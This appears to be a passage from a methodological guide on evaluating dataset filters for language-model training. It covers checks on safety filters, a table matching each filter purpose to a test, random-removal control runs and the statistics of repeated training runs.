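Safety filters need to be checked against expert judgement and by testing a model trained on the filtered data. Experts can judge whether a document contains dangerous instructions, but the filter is meant to keep a model from learning them, and only testing the model can measure that. A small model may do badly on such a test simply because it is weak, so a low score doesn't prove that the filter caught the dangerous documents.

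### Matching the test to the purpose

| Purpose of the filter | Main test | Additional check |
|---|---|---|
| Better pretraining text | Train models with and without the filter | Human review of removed text, including by dialect and region |
| Better fine-tuning examples | Train with and without the filter | Expert review of whether answers are correct |
| Valid benchmark questions | Expert review of kept and removed questions | Whether the filter removes correct but difficult questions |
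| Correct labels | Expert review of kept and changed labels | Separate error rates for hard cases |
| Legal compliance | Trained reviewers' estimate of forbidden items left | Targeted searches for known types of violation |
| Less dangerous knowledge | Expert review of kept text and tests of the trained model | Tests of useful knowledge in related subjects |

The human review in the first row matters because few standard tests would detect the loss of nearly all the writing in a dialect.

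When comparing models trained on the original and filtered datasets, the builder should include a third version with the same amount of text removed at random. This separates the effect of the filter's choices from the effect of having less data. The builder should also test the models on data the filter hasn't cleaned, which would have made the small gains from *Multi-News+* easier to interpret.

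Repeated runs are important when the expected gain is small. If scores vary between identical runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the difference between two single runs has a 95% margin of error of about 1.4 points. Five runs of each version would reduce that to about 0.6. A builder who can't do repeated runs at full size can use smaller models, then check the most promising filters on a larger one.

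If the two tests conflict, the human labels can help explain why. Suppose a pretraining filter improves the model even though people think half the pages it removed were good. Reading those pages might show that most are near-copies of pages the filter kept, in which case the builder has little reason to restore them. If they are the only pages about a subject that the benchmarks don't cover, the builder should restore them despite the better benchmark score.
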